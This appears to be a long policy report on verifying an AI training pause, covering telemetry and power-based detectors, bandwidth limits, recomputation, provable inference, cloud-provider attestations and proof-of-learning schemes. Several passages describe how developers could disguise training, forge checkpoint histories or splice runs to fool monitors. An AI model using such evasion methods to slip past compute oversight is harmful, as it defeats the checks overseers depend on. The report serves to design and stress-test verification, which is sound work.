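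Inference is harder to distinguish from training by network traffic when the served model is very large. The chips that share one copy of the model exchange intermediate results for every token, so traffic among them is heavy during both training and inference. If a copy needs several racks, that traffic runs over the same cables where a verifier would look for gradients. Some operators also process prompts on one set of chips and generate answers on another, which requires moving a lot of data between the two sets.

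In reinforcement learning (RL), the chips that generate attempts only need to send out text. The five-week RL run described earlier produced 4 trillion tokens on 100,000 chips. With 100 chips to a rack, each rack would send out about 5 kilobytes per second, no more than a busy chatbot might send. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for how AI companies could report their computing, counts RL attempts as "internal inference", together with evaluations and coding agents. Records kept under this proposal therefore need a separate column for whether an output feeds into training.

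*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that gradients travel only on a cluster's internal network. This traffic can't be seen from outside the data center, so a verifier needs access to the building or to readings from the chips.

### Classifying work by power and telemetry

Nvidia's chips report their own power draw, temperature, memory use and similar readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other computing on nine types of chip. The classifier they built from these recordings recognized training with 98.2% accuracy. A classifier built on one type of data center chip was more than 90% accurate on other types. The readings reveal no weights or data, and collecting them doesn't slow the chips.

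These error rates are still a problem at scale. The classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. If 1,000 of a data center's 100,000 chips were training, one round of readings would produce about 990 correct alarms and 3,000 false ones. Repeated readings would help if the errors were random, but an ordinary service that resembles training would probably keep being flagged all day.

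The operator's software also reports the readings and could falsify them, so Rahman and Tajdari's result depends on hardware that protects the counters from tampering. An external sensor avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data, and the weight update did the most to distinguish training.

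Both teams also tried to disguise training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected only 43% to 87% of the hardest cases. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught three of the four disguises they tested at least 99% of the time, and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. An extra rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%, but they wrote the rule for that disguise, and a determined developer would look for a new one. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a monitor can slow covert training even when it fails to detect it.

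A verifier can record the permitted work and treat everything else as suspicious, without having to guess how training might be disguised. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on an H200, using a monitor built from recordings of the chip's supply current while it idled and did inference. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

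The chip was idle for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours, so the test is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur during normal service. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should cause. The model in the experiment had 168 million weights, roughly 6,000 times fewer than the hypothetical frontier model, and ran on a single chip.

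The monitor's accuracy also depends on its recordings of permitted work, which the verifier has to make on the operator's chips. When training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely. It still raised no alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would have had no sign that it was broken. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recordings being made and regularly test the monitor with known training that resembles what an operator might hide.

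An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Non-AI computing also set off the monitor, as did a training run that discarded every update. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation rather than a verdict.

For whole data centers, the evidence comes from simulations. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a detector on power data from a mathematical model of a site, and the detector could find training hidden among declared inference. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same researchers, calculates the maximum amount of secret computing that is possible at a given power reading. Kimpson reports that this limit is much lower if the verifier can also re-run the declared work.

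A current probe does not slow the operator's workloads, but somebody has to install and guard one for each monitored chip. The probe could also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover a model's structure and even its weights. Their classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 of the measurements, so a verifier could perhaps use a much slower probe that reveals less.

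### Slowing the links between racks

A verifier can make training impractical, instead of trying to recognize it, with the kind of bandwidth limit that Scher and Thiergart suggest. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay based on a week's research, describes two ways to do this. Operators could unplug the fast cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes per second, and use ordinary connections of about 100 megabytes per second. Or devices on the cables could check that each rack sends and receives no more than 100 kilobytes per second.

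The second limit is low, but probably just enough for text. Google reported in October 2025 that it was processing about 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, and late that year it had computing capacity equal to roughly 3 million H100s. That averages about 17,000 tokens per second for each rack of 100 chips, or some 67 KB per second, which leaves little room for busy hours. (The essay arrives at 20 KB because it uses Google's figure from May 2025, 480 trillion tokens a month.)

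The delay that a slow link adds to each training step is

delay = size of the update / speed of the link

if each rack holds one copy of the model and sends one complete update per step. (Real systems divide the traffic more cleverly, so this is a rough estimate.) The essay uses an update of 10 GB, and the trillion-weight model would produce one of about a terabyte:

| Link between racks | Delay for a 10 GB update | Delay for a 1 TB update |
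|---|---|---|
| 400 GB per second | 0.025 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 100 MB per second | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| 100 KB per second | 28 hours | 116 days |

If the hypothetical five-week pretraining run uses batches of 100 million tokens, it needs 200,000 steps of about 15 seconds each. With a delay of 2.8 hours per step, the run would take more than 60 years.

Developers don't have to train this way, though. According to the essay, published methods can compress updates about a hundredfold with little loss, which would shrink the terabyte to 10 GB. The run would then take about nine months at 100 MB per second. Google researchers have also trained models whose copies exchange updates about 2,000 times less often than usual. Companies developed this technique partly for training across distant sites. If it worked for the trillion-weight model, exchanging uncompressed updates at 100 MB per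 second would lengthen the run by only a third. Unplugging the fast cables is therefore not enough by itself. At 100 KB per second, however, a single uncompressed exchange would still take almost four months.

Bandwidth limits are less effective against reinforcement learning (RL). At 5 KB per second, the model's attempts fit through a slow link, so the main obstacle is the delay in sending out new weights. The essay argues that developers could work around this delay too, and that bandwidth limits might hardly slow RL unless verifiers combined them with other checks.

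The method's main advantage is its simplicity. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that a slow cable can't carry more data than its physical limit, even if an attacker defeats all the security software. There is a precedent in the upload limits that Anthropic has adopted to make its models' weights harder to steal, according to Rinberg, a researcher at the company. Those limits apply to data leaving Anthropic's systems rather than to traffic between racks, but they too rely on weights being larger than text.

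An honest operator could not use the restricted racks to serve a model or run a permitted safety experiment that needs more than one rack. 100 KB per second is also too little for a busy image or video service. The operator would need a separate fast channel that carries only approved weights to load a new model in a reasonable time.

### Proofs of compartmentalization

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 conference paper, tries to turn the difference in communication into a property that a verifier can check. The paper calls a workload compartmentalized if, roughly, it consists of small, independent pieces.

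With fixed weights and software, an answer at the end of a million-token conversation depends on about 4 MB of text and, by the rule of thumb used earlier, about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of computation. The final weights of the hypothetical frontier model depend on 20 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 60 million times as much computation. If a verifier could confirm that everything a data center produces depends on as little data and computation as such an answer, that would seem to rule out a frontier training run there.

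"Proof" here means a protocol that a data center can pass or fail. Passing is meant to establish that the data center's workloads are compartmentalized. To conclude that no frontier training is happening, one also has to accept that inference is naturally compartmentalized and that frontier training cannot be. The paper argues for both claims, and it argues that a data center could not pass during a frontier run even with a training algorithm designed to defeat the check.

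That is a strong claim, because it covers algorithms that nobody has invented yet. The essay on slowing AI training disagrees. It sees no reason why training must always need more communication than inference, and expects that developers with enough time, or with capable AI researchers, could find methods that need far less. For today's pretraining, the compartmentalization argument seems stronger, because a single set of weights has to be trained on all the data. It is less clear whether the argument holds for a model made of many small parts that a developer trains separately. The protocol would also have to cover all of a developer's sites, because a building that only generates RL attempts might pass while another building updates the weights.

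The paper's stated aim is to let developers keep their secrets and continue inference. If the protocols achieve this, they would burden an honest company less than a general inspection would, but any permitted training large enough to lack the property would have to run on other chips.

### Recomputing a sample of outputs

A verifier can also check directly that a data center's answers came from the model it is supposed to be running. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, describes a design along these lines:

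1. The developer declares which model and software it is running.
2. Devices called network taps record the traffic in and out of the servers, and the developer commits to the records so that it can't change them later.
3. The verifier picks a random sample.
4. A computer in a room with no outside connection re-runs the sampled requests and compares the results.

If the answers match, nobody slipped gradients or new weights into the sampled traffic. But they can differ even when nobody cheats. Chips round numbers, and the rounding can vary with the type of chip, the software and the number of requests a chip handles at once, which occasionally changes a word. The verifier therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, and a cheat can use that tolerance. According to the essay on slowing AI training, current prototypes leave about 1% of the traffic unexplained, but reliably stopping hidden RL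 this way would require less than 0.01%.

*TOPLOC* makes progress on the noise by comparing compact fingerprints of a model's internal calculations instead of comparing only the text. In tests, it detected every unauthorized change to the model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms, and it worked across different types of chip. But it is designed to catch a provider that serves customers a different model from the one it advertises, which is easier than catching a state or company that is trying to hide a training run.

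Even perfect matches wouldn't show that the chips did nothing else. A server could process every request as declared and use its spare capacity for training. The essay therefore suggests comparing the computing or memory that the declared requests need with what the servers have. Its author thinks that the declared work would have to account for more than 95% of the total. That could be difficult even for an honest company. In one of Dean and Larsen's illustrative breakdowns of a company's computing, 7% of the capacity is idle. Customer demand also rises and falls during the day. The operator might have to switch off spare chips or give them other work that the verifier can check.

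Another option is to fill the servers' unused memory with random data every few minutes and request samples to check that the data is there. This would erase any hidden checkpoint, but it would have to cover more than 99.99% of a rack's memory, which may be impractical, according to the essay.

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, two companies describe test systems they were building in 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is working on a recomputation pilot with network taps on one rack of H200s. Lucid Computing runs a testbed of racks with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures. Both systems are small but use the same kinds of chips as real data centers. One essayist who wrote about slowing AI training has become more optimistic and now thinks recomputation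 and memory checks are probably workable on short notice.

Recomputation takes little computing power because the sample can be small. Protecting secrets is harder, because the developer's weights, software and some customers' prompts all have to enter the verification room. Both sides have to trust that room, and a developer might reasonably refuse to put its best model in one that a rival had helped to equip.

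### FlashProve

Cryptography could remove the need to show anyone the weights. A zkSNARK is a short proof that someone carried out a calculation correctly, which others can check without seeing its secret inputs. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that produces these proofs for language models. The developer first publishes a commitment, which ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It can then prove that a particular answer came from those weights.

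*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights on each token. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. After that, one H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. Per chip, proving was about 72 times slower than normal inference, or 94 times at the heaviest load. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes the best earlier proofs as thousands of times slower, so this is a large improvement.

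Proving every answer would probably be too expensive for a developer, but a random sample could be enough. If 1% of the recorded answers were false, a sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false answer. At FlashProve's speed, a single H100 could prove 299 answers of 1,024 tokens in about 46 minutes, and checking the proofs one after another would take 85 minutes. A larger model would take longer. The verifier would still need taps or some other record of the traffic, so that the developer couldn't choose which answers to prove.

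Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that the protocol accepts only true statements and keeps the weights secret. This doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so people have to check that by hand. Nobody has formally verified the software that produces the protocol's proofs. A bug in that software shouldn't make a false proof pass, because a separate program does the checking, but it could leak information about the weights.

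During a pause, FlashProve could show that customers in March were still using the model the developer had committed to in February, but not that the developer had trained nothing else. Anthropic describes such proofs only as one possible part of a set of tools for verifying limits on AI development. Proving how a model was trained is a separate, harder problem.

### Forbidding training or checking it

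Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between verifying that chips do only inference and verifying that training stays within agreed limits. The first is probably easier and suits a pause that forbids all training, while the second would allow some training to continue. Lui warns against putting most of the available technical and political effort into the first. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that knowing roughly what fraction of a company's computing went to training does little to show whether that training was allowed.

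Both points apply to the pauses of 2026, since OpenAI and Anthropic each continued some training. A perfect detector would have found training at OpenAI in August, but much of it would have been permitted. A developer could instead put only the chips that serve customers behind slow links, with regular recomputation. But in the earlier example, where 60,000 of 100,000 chips are restricted, the other 40,000 could reach the clause's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 hours at the assumed chip speed. The verifier would have to inspect the jobs on those 40,000 chips to find out which model each job was training and how far the training had got.

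## Can a cloud provider vouch for a developer it has invested in?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from cloud providers, which own data centers and let customers use the chips inside. A provider already collects some of the evidence an inspector would want, and the developer can't edit the provider's records. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which supply many of those chips, are also among the developers' largest shareholders.

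### What a provider can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, used interviews and published privacy policies to work out what providers know about their customers:

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Could the customer hide or fake it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, login locations | Yes | Much of it |
| Type of chips requested, hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly |
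| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, settings | No | Already hidden |

Researchers conclude that a provider could probably recognize large-scale pretraining and inference, and could estimate how much compute each used, but could not tell which model a customer was training or on what data. Reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to classify.

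A provider that hosts the developer's files could also look for signs of training in storage, since a training run would add very large checkpoints at regular intervals. Encryption would hide the files' contents, though, and the developer might just be backing up an old model.

Bills are the hardest records to fake, but they may reveal little about whether a developer has paused. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses their capacity. Under such a contract, idle chips can cost as much as busy ones, so the provider would have to report how heavily the chips were used as well as what it charged for them.

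Old chip reservations could be more useful for judging whether Anthropic's delay changed its plans. If the company had booked a large block of connected chips starting in November and then canceled, its provider would have a record of the booking dated before the announcement. A developer that rents the same chips all year would have no such booking.

Customers can hide data from the provider by keeping their own encryption keys and using Confidential Computing. Contracts and privacy law also limit what a provider may look at and whom it may tell. Heim and colleagues note that even detailed technical measurements could expose something about a customer's data. But providers do hand over records in response to enforceable government requests. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its pause could waive its own right to confidentiality, but not the rights of the people who use its models.

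### A statement that a provider could sign

Suppose a developer has agreed to the clause drafted earlier, which limits its training from 1 February to 1 May 2027. If the developer consents, its provider could sign the statement in the left column below. The threshold of 1,000 chips is only an example.

| The provider states | What this leaves open |
|---|---|
| "From 1 February to 1 May 2027, we supplied the chips in Annex A to the Developer and every affiliate known to us." | Chips from other suppliers, and accounts that the provider has not connected to the developer |
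| "Annex B gives, for each hour, how many of these chips were running, how busy they were and how much power they used, by our own meters." | What the chips were calculating |
| "By the method in Annex C, no group of more than 1,000 chips showed signs of pretraining for more than a day." | RL, disguised training and smaller runs (325 chips could reach the clause's limit for one model in three months) |
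| "Chips that we could not identify as doing inference performed at most the number of operations in Annex D." | Whether that work was training, and whether any of the apparent inference fed into training |
| "We did not see the Developer's code, data or weights." | Which models the developer ran or changed |
| "Annex E lists our shares in the Developer, our contracts with it and our competing products. The Verifier may examine our original records." | Whether these interests influenced the statement |

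A provider could not truthfully sign the statement the public most wants, "no frontier training took place", because it doesn't know whether any did. Adding "to the best of our knowledge" would make the statement true but nearly useless, unless the provider also explained what it had checked.

The number in Annex D matters most. In the five-week RL run described earlier, updating the weights took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If separate chips did the updates and the provider noticed that their work was not inference, the number would be more than twice the clause's limit for all training combined, and the developer would have to explain it. But if every chip alternated between generating text and updating weights, the provider might classify all of it as inference. An honest developer could also have a high number if it did a lot of work that the provider couldn't classify.

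### Who owns what

In January 2025, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for competition and consumer protection, published a study of the three largest partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws partly on internal documents that the five companies submitted up to September 2024. The sums involved have since grown enormously:

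| Partnership | Invested by January 2025 | Cloud spending promised by then | Latest stake | Latest cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" | About 27% (October 2025) | A further $250 billion (October 2025) |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion | 14.6% (November 2026) | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | 13.4% (November 2026) | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 |

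Microsoft announced the newer OpenAI figures when OpenAI restructured, and later share sales may have diluted Microsoft's stake. The newer Anthropic figures come from the company's IPO prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price, Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Neither company can vote its shares, so neither can use them to direct what Anthropic trains.

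EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June and could provide another $15 billion under a financing agreement. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's funding depends on how many chips arrive and how much revenue the company earns. Anthropic blacked out the exact targets in the published contracts.

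The providers also earn money from the developers in other ways. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June. Sales through cloud providers' marketplaces, on which the providers keep a fee, made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Microsoft now has a financial interest in both developers, since it has bought Anthropic shares and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion with it.

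These ties can give a provider more information than an ordinary cloud contract. FTC staff found that at least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other's teams. At least one provider tracked its partner's revenue weekly, and at least one had a right to advance notice of important decisions. Engineers who work beside the developer's researchers might well know whether a training run had stopped. The published version omits which partnership had which terms, and the terms may have changed since 2024. However, the provider best placed to know that a developer had broken a pause may also have the most money at stake.

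### What a provider gains and loses by telling the truth

Suppose Amazon noticed in February that Anthropic was breaking a promise not to train. If news of the breach cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on paper. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year. Amazon could also lose marketplace fees, and other customers might worry about how closely Amazon was watching them.

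The minimum payments remove one reason for a provider to help a developer cheat, because the developer owes them even if a pause leaves the chips idle. The FTC report quotes one provider's internal view that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. A provider's largest potential loss is on its shares in the developer.

Google and Amazon also compete with Anthropic, which gives them an opposing incentive. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers, and Amazon has its own Nova models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may learn things about its operations that help them compete, so it has a good reason not to give them more access for verification. A false accusation against Anthropic could also win Google customers, though it would lower the value of Google's stake. Lina Khan,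 who opened the FTC study when she chaired the agency, told Axios in November that the shareholdings create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

A verifier can use these incentives to weigh a provider's statements. An accusation from Amazon that Anthropic had broken a pause would be fairly strong evidence, because Amazon would probably lose money by making it. A clean report from Amazon would be weaker evidence, because Amazon profits from giving one. An accusation from Google would need more checking than one from Amazon, because Google has more to gain from a rival's trouble.

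Lying is also risky for the provider, because investors or regulators could sue and thousands of other customers depend on its honesty. But a provider can avoid that risk by promising less, or by not looking closely enough to find out whether the developer has stopped. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, argues that companies often suppress their failures. In the corporate scandals he lists, from Equity Funding in 1973 to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, insiders knew well before outsiders did, and a provider with engineers inside the developer is partly an insider.

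### Why a provider couldn't be the auditor

Amazon has invested in Anthropic, so US securities rules would not let it audit Anthropic's accounts. Under Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-X, an accounting firm is not independent if it directly owns any of its client's shares. Most loans and direct business relationships between the two also disqualify it. The general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor could judge impartially. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also bans audit firms from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit and requires lead audit partners to rotate off a client after five years.

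Their shareholdings alone would disqualify Amazon and Google under the rule. They would also be checking their own meters and bills, and auditing one's own work counts as a threat to independence under the same rule.

A bank is a better comparison. Auditors who want to know how much cash a company has can ask its bank. The bank may have lent the company money, and nobody expects it to be independent, but its answer is useful because the company didn't write it. The auditors do have to get that answer directly from the bank. The Italian food company Parmalat collapsed in 2003 after Bank of America declared that a letter confirming about €4 billion in an account was a forgery. A pause verifier should likewise get the cloud provider's statement directly from the provider, not through the developer.

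### Making the statement more reliable

Signed statements from Google, Amazon and Microsoft would cover more chips than a statement from only one of them. But each provider sees only its own chips, so none could confirm what the others said. The statements would also leave out other suppliers, such as the chip company Broadcom, which leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary. Minimum payments to the three providers make up about 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure, much of it for future years. A verifier would need the full list of suppliers to work out what share of the chips the statements covered.

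An outside auditor with access to the providers' records would be a bigger improvement. It could compare the developer's scheduler records with the provider's meters. If the scheduler listed 5,000 chips as idle while the meters showed them at full power, at least one record would be wrong. To fool the auditor, both companies would have to falsify the same hours in matching ways. The auditor would also need the unredacted contracts to see how much capacity each supplier had promised. It should own no shares in any of the companies, and the developer should not be able to choose or dismiss it.

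Most of the necessary records already exist, so such an audit could begin as soon as the companies agreed. But it would not identify which model a chip was training. Heim and colleagues think Confidential Computing might eventually let a developer prove such details without revealing its code or data, but that needs more research.

Legal penalties for lying would help too. Knowingly lying to a US federal agency about something material is a crime, punishable in most cases by up to five years in prison, so a signed statement to an agency would carry more weight than a press release. But a provider could avoid these penalties by saying nothing, so the law would also have to require it to file a statement. The provider would also have to be required to keep its detailed measurements long enough for someone to check them.

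The closest American proposal would not have required cloud providers to report on OpenAI or Anthropic, because it covered only foreign customers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when those customers train highly capable models. The department had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the reporting duty. The identification duty rested on a 2021 order.

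Heim and colleagues suggested extending the records to domestic customers that use enough compute to train a frontier model. Providers could also refuse to supply the chips until the developer proved that it had notified the government. To verify a pause, a monthly report of each large customer's chips and how busy they were would be more useful than proof of identity, since the identities of developers such as OpenAI are already known.

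A foreign state would want more evidence than an American form signed by an American company. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, none of which relies on a provider's word. They want both sides to vet the devices that monitor the chips, whereas the draft statement above relies on the provider's own meters.

### When the developer owns the data center

Google trains Gemini in its own data centers, so the cloud provider and the developer are the same company. Heim and colleagues would apply cloud providers' duties to computing that a company supplies to itself, so that a developer could not escape them by claiming to have no provider. But the company whose promise is in doubt would sign the resulting records.

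Other businesses still know something about such a site. The electricity supplier knows how much power the site takes from the grid, and the chip manufacturer knows how many chips it delivered. A landlord or maintenance contractor may know how many racks are running. None of them would normally see the traffic between servers or how busy each chip is, which a provider would use to recognize pretraining.

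Leased chips can leave a similar gap. Broadcom should know how much equipment it has leased to Anthropic's subsidiary, but it may not be able to see how the equipment is being used. If nobody outside the developer monitors what the chips are doing, a verifier has to send its own inspectors and install its own sensors.

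## Can logs, checkpoints and hashes show that a model has not advanced?

A cloud provider can report how busy its chips were, but usually only the developer can tell which model they were training. The developer's software saves checkpoints, records the order of the training data and logs the model's error at every step. These files could help an outsider verify a pause, provided the developer can't secretly rewrite them later.

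### Publishing the hash of a checkpoint

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one weight out of a trillion gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer can publish a model's hash without revealing the model.

Suppose a developer hashes its latest checkpoint on 1 February, the first day of the pause in the clause drafted earlier, and publishes the 64-character hash. On 1 May it gives the verifier access to the file, and the verifier hashes it again. If the hashes match, the developer already had this exact file on 1 February.

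The match doesn't rule out another model. The developer could have copied the checkpoint on 1 February, trained the copy for three months and kept the original for the inspection. It could also have hashed an old checkpoint instead of its latest one. Asking for the hash of every checkpoint wouldn't help unless the verifier had another way to find out how many there were.

The hash becomes more useful when the developer releases its next model. Suppose a much better model appears on 3 May, and the developer says it trained the model from the February checkpoint in the two days since the pause ended. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips can do about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two days. If the improvement took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, most of the training must have happened earlier or on other chips. But the verifier can make this argument only if it knows how the developer produced the new weights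 from the old ones.

Ordinary training logs are poor evidence that a model has not advanced. A developer that paused training from 1 February to 1 May would have no log entries for that period, but so would one that kept training and deleted the entries.

### Proof-of-learning

A better record is one that the verifier can test by repeating some of the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed one for settling who had trained a stolen model and for checking training done on strangers' computers. It works like this:

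1. The developer saves a checkpoint every so many steps, where a step is one update of the weights. It also records which data it used in each step and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of the updates.
2. It hashes the data so that it can't substitute other data later. It then encrypts the whole record for the verifier, signs it and can have it timestamped.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. They should look like random numbers of the declared kind, or come from an earlier model that has its own record.
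4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and picks the largest moves.
5. For each of these, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the steps on the recorded data and compares the result with the later checkpoint. A difference below an agreed tolerance counts as a match.

The verifier picks the largest weight changes because real training mostly proceeds in small ones, while a forger would probably need a large one somewhere to reach the final weights.

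The scheme is meant to make forging a record at least as expensive as training the model. That would deter a thief who wants to claim a model without paying to train it, but a developer hiding a training run has already paid for the training and may be willing to spend much more on a false history. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore want a record that resists forgery even by someone with more computing power than the original run used.

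*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) showed that forgery was also easier than Jia and colleagues had hoped. Choi and colleagues describe several attacks. A forger can choose supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the finished model, or make up data that pushes the weights in a desired direction. It can also join the beginning of one run to the end of another, which hides the data used in the missing part.

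### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues try to block these attacks with two additions. In their scheme, the developer gives the verifier a transcript of the run, consisting of the data, code and checkpoints.

The first addition ties the random choices to the dataset. The developer hashes its dataset and uses the result to set both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in the dataset changes both unpredictably, so the developer can't pick a convenient starting point. It also can't tailor data to a particular moment in the run, because it has to choose the data before it knows what the weights will be then.

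The second addition is a memorization test. Just after a model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. The verifier calculates

memorization = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage

for a sample of passages at several checkpoints. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage. If somebody made up the checkpoint, there is no jump. With a sample of 1% of the data, these tests cost about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The verifier can then repeat only the segments that look suspicious.

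In experiments with GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights, the tests exposed joined runs and made-up checkpoints. The memorization test couldn't detect secret extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which passages to test. But when the researchers added 5% computer code to one segment, the weights moved noticeably farther than usual, and re-running the segment confirmed the addition. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments would still go undetected. Choi and colleagues don't claim their methods are provably secure.

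The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning (RL), where the model generates its training data during the run, so the developer can't hash the data beforehand.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because the verifier needs the developer's data, weights and code. Shavit's earlier paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests giving the verifier only hashes at first. The developer would later load the matching files onto a cluster that both sides trust. The cluster would have no outside connection and would keep no data after the check. The verifier would learn the result but never see the files.

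### Sealing the record before the checks

More recent schemes rely on random checks. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the developer hashes a record of every step and seals the whole set before anyone knows which steps the auditor will choose. The auditor then chooses steps using random numbers from a public source, although the prototype generated them locally. Sealing stops the developer from editing the record later, but Xia and colleagues point out that it doesn't make the record true. The auditor can test whether it is true only by re-running the steps.

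In a fine-tuning test on a model with 7 billion weights, the system's random audit caught a false report of how far the weights had moved. But a small audit can easily miss rare cheating. An auditor who checks ten steps at random from a 200-step run has a 5% chance of catching a single false step, and a 41% chance of catching at least one of ten false steps.

The auditor can improve its odds of catching some kinds of cheating by concentrating on steps where the model's error or weights changed unusually. These steps included 9 of the 15 in which the researchers had used the wrong learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped the update. The targeted audit took 49% to 67% less time than a purely random one with the same chance of success when the learning rate was wrong, but 38% more time when the update was skipped and the step didn't look unusual.

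Re-running even a small sample of a frontier model's training steps would take a lot of compute. The hypothetical pretraining run has 200,000 steps of about 420 chip-hours each, and under the earlier sampling calculation the verifier would check 59 of them at random. If the developer saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, the verifier would need to repeat about 50 steps on average to reach and check each sampled step. That comes to about 3,000 steps, or 1.2 million chip-hours, which would take 1,000 chips more than seven weeks.

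Saving a checkpoint every ten steps would cut this to less than six days. But the developer would then have 20,000 checkpoints of at least two terabytes each, at two bytes per weight. A full checkpoint is larger, because it also needs the state of the training software and the position in the data. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, reduces the storage needed. The scientist regularly records a hash covering the latest checkpoints, keeps the randomly chosen segments and deletes the rest. Using this method to verify a pause would require choosing segments during training, so the verifier would have to be involved from the start.

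### Why a re-run gives slightly different numbers

Rounding can change the weights that an honest re-run produces, just as it can change a recomputed answer. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

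Training involves enormous numbers of such additions, which chips do in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many chips share the work. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes of differing results. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Different chips also generate different "random" numbers from the same seed.

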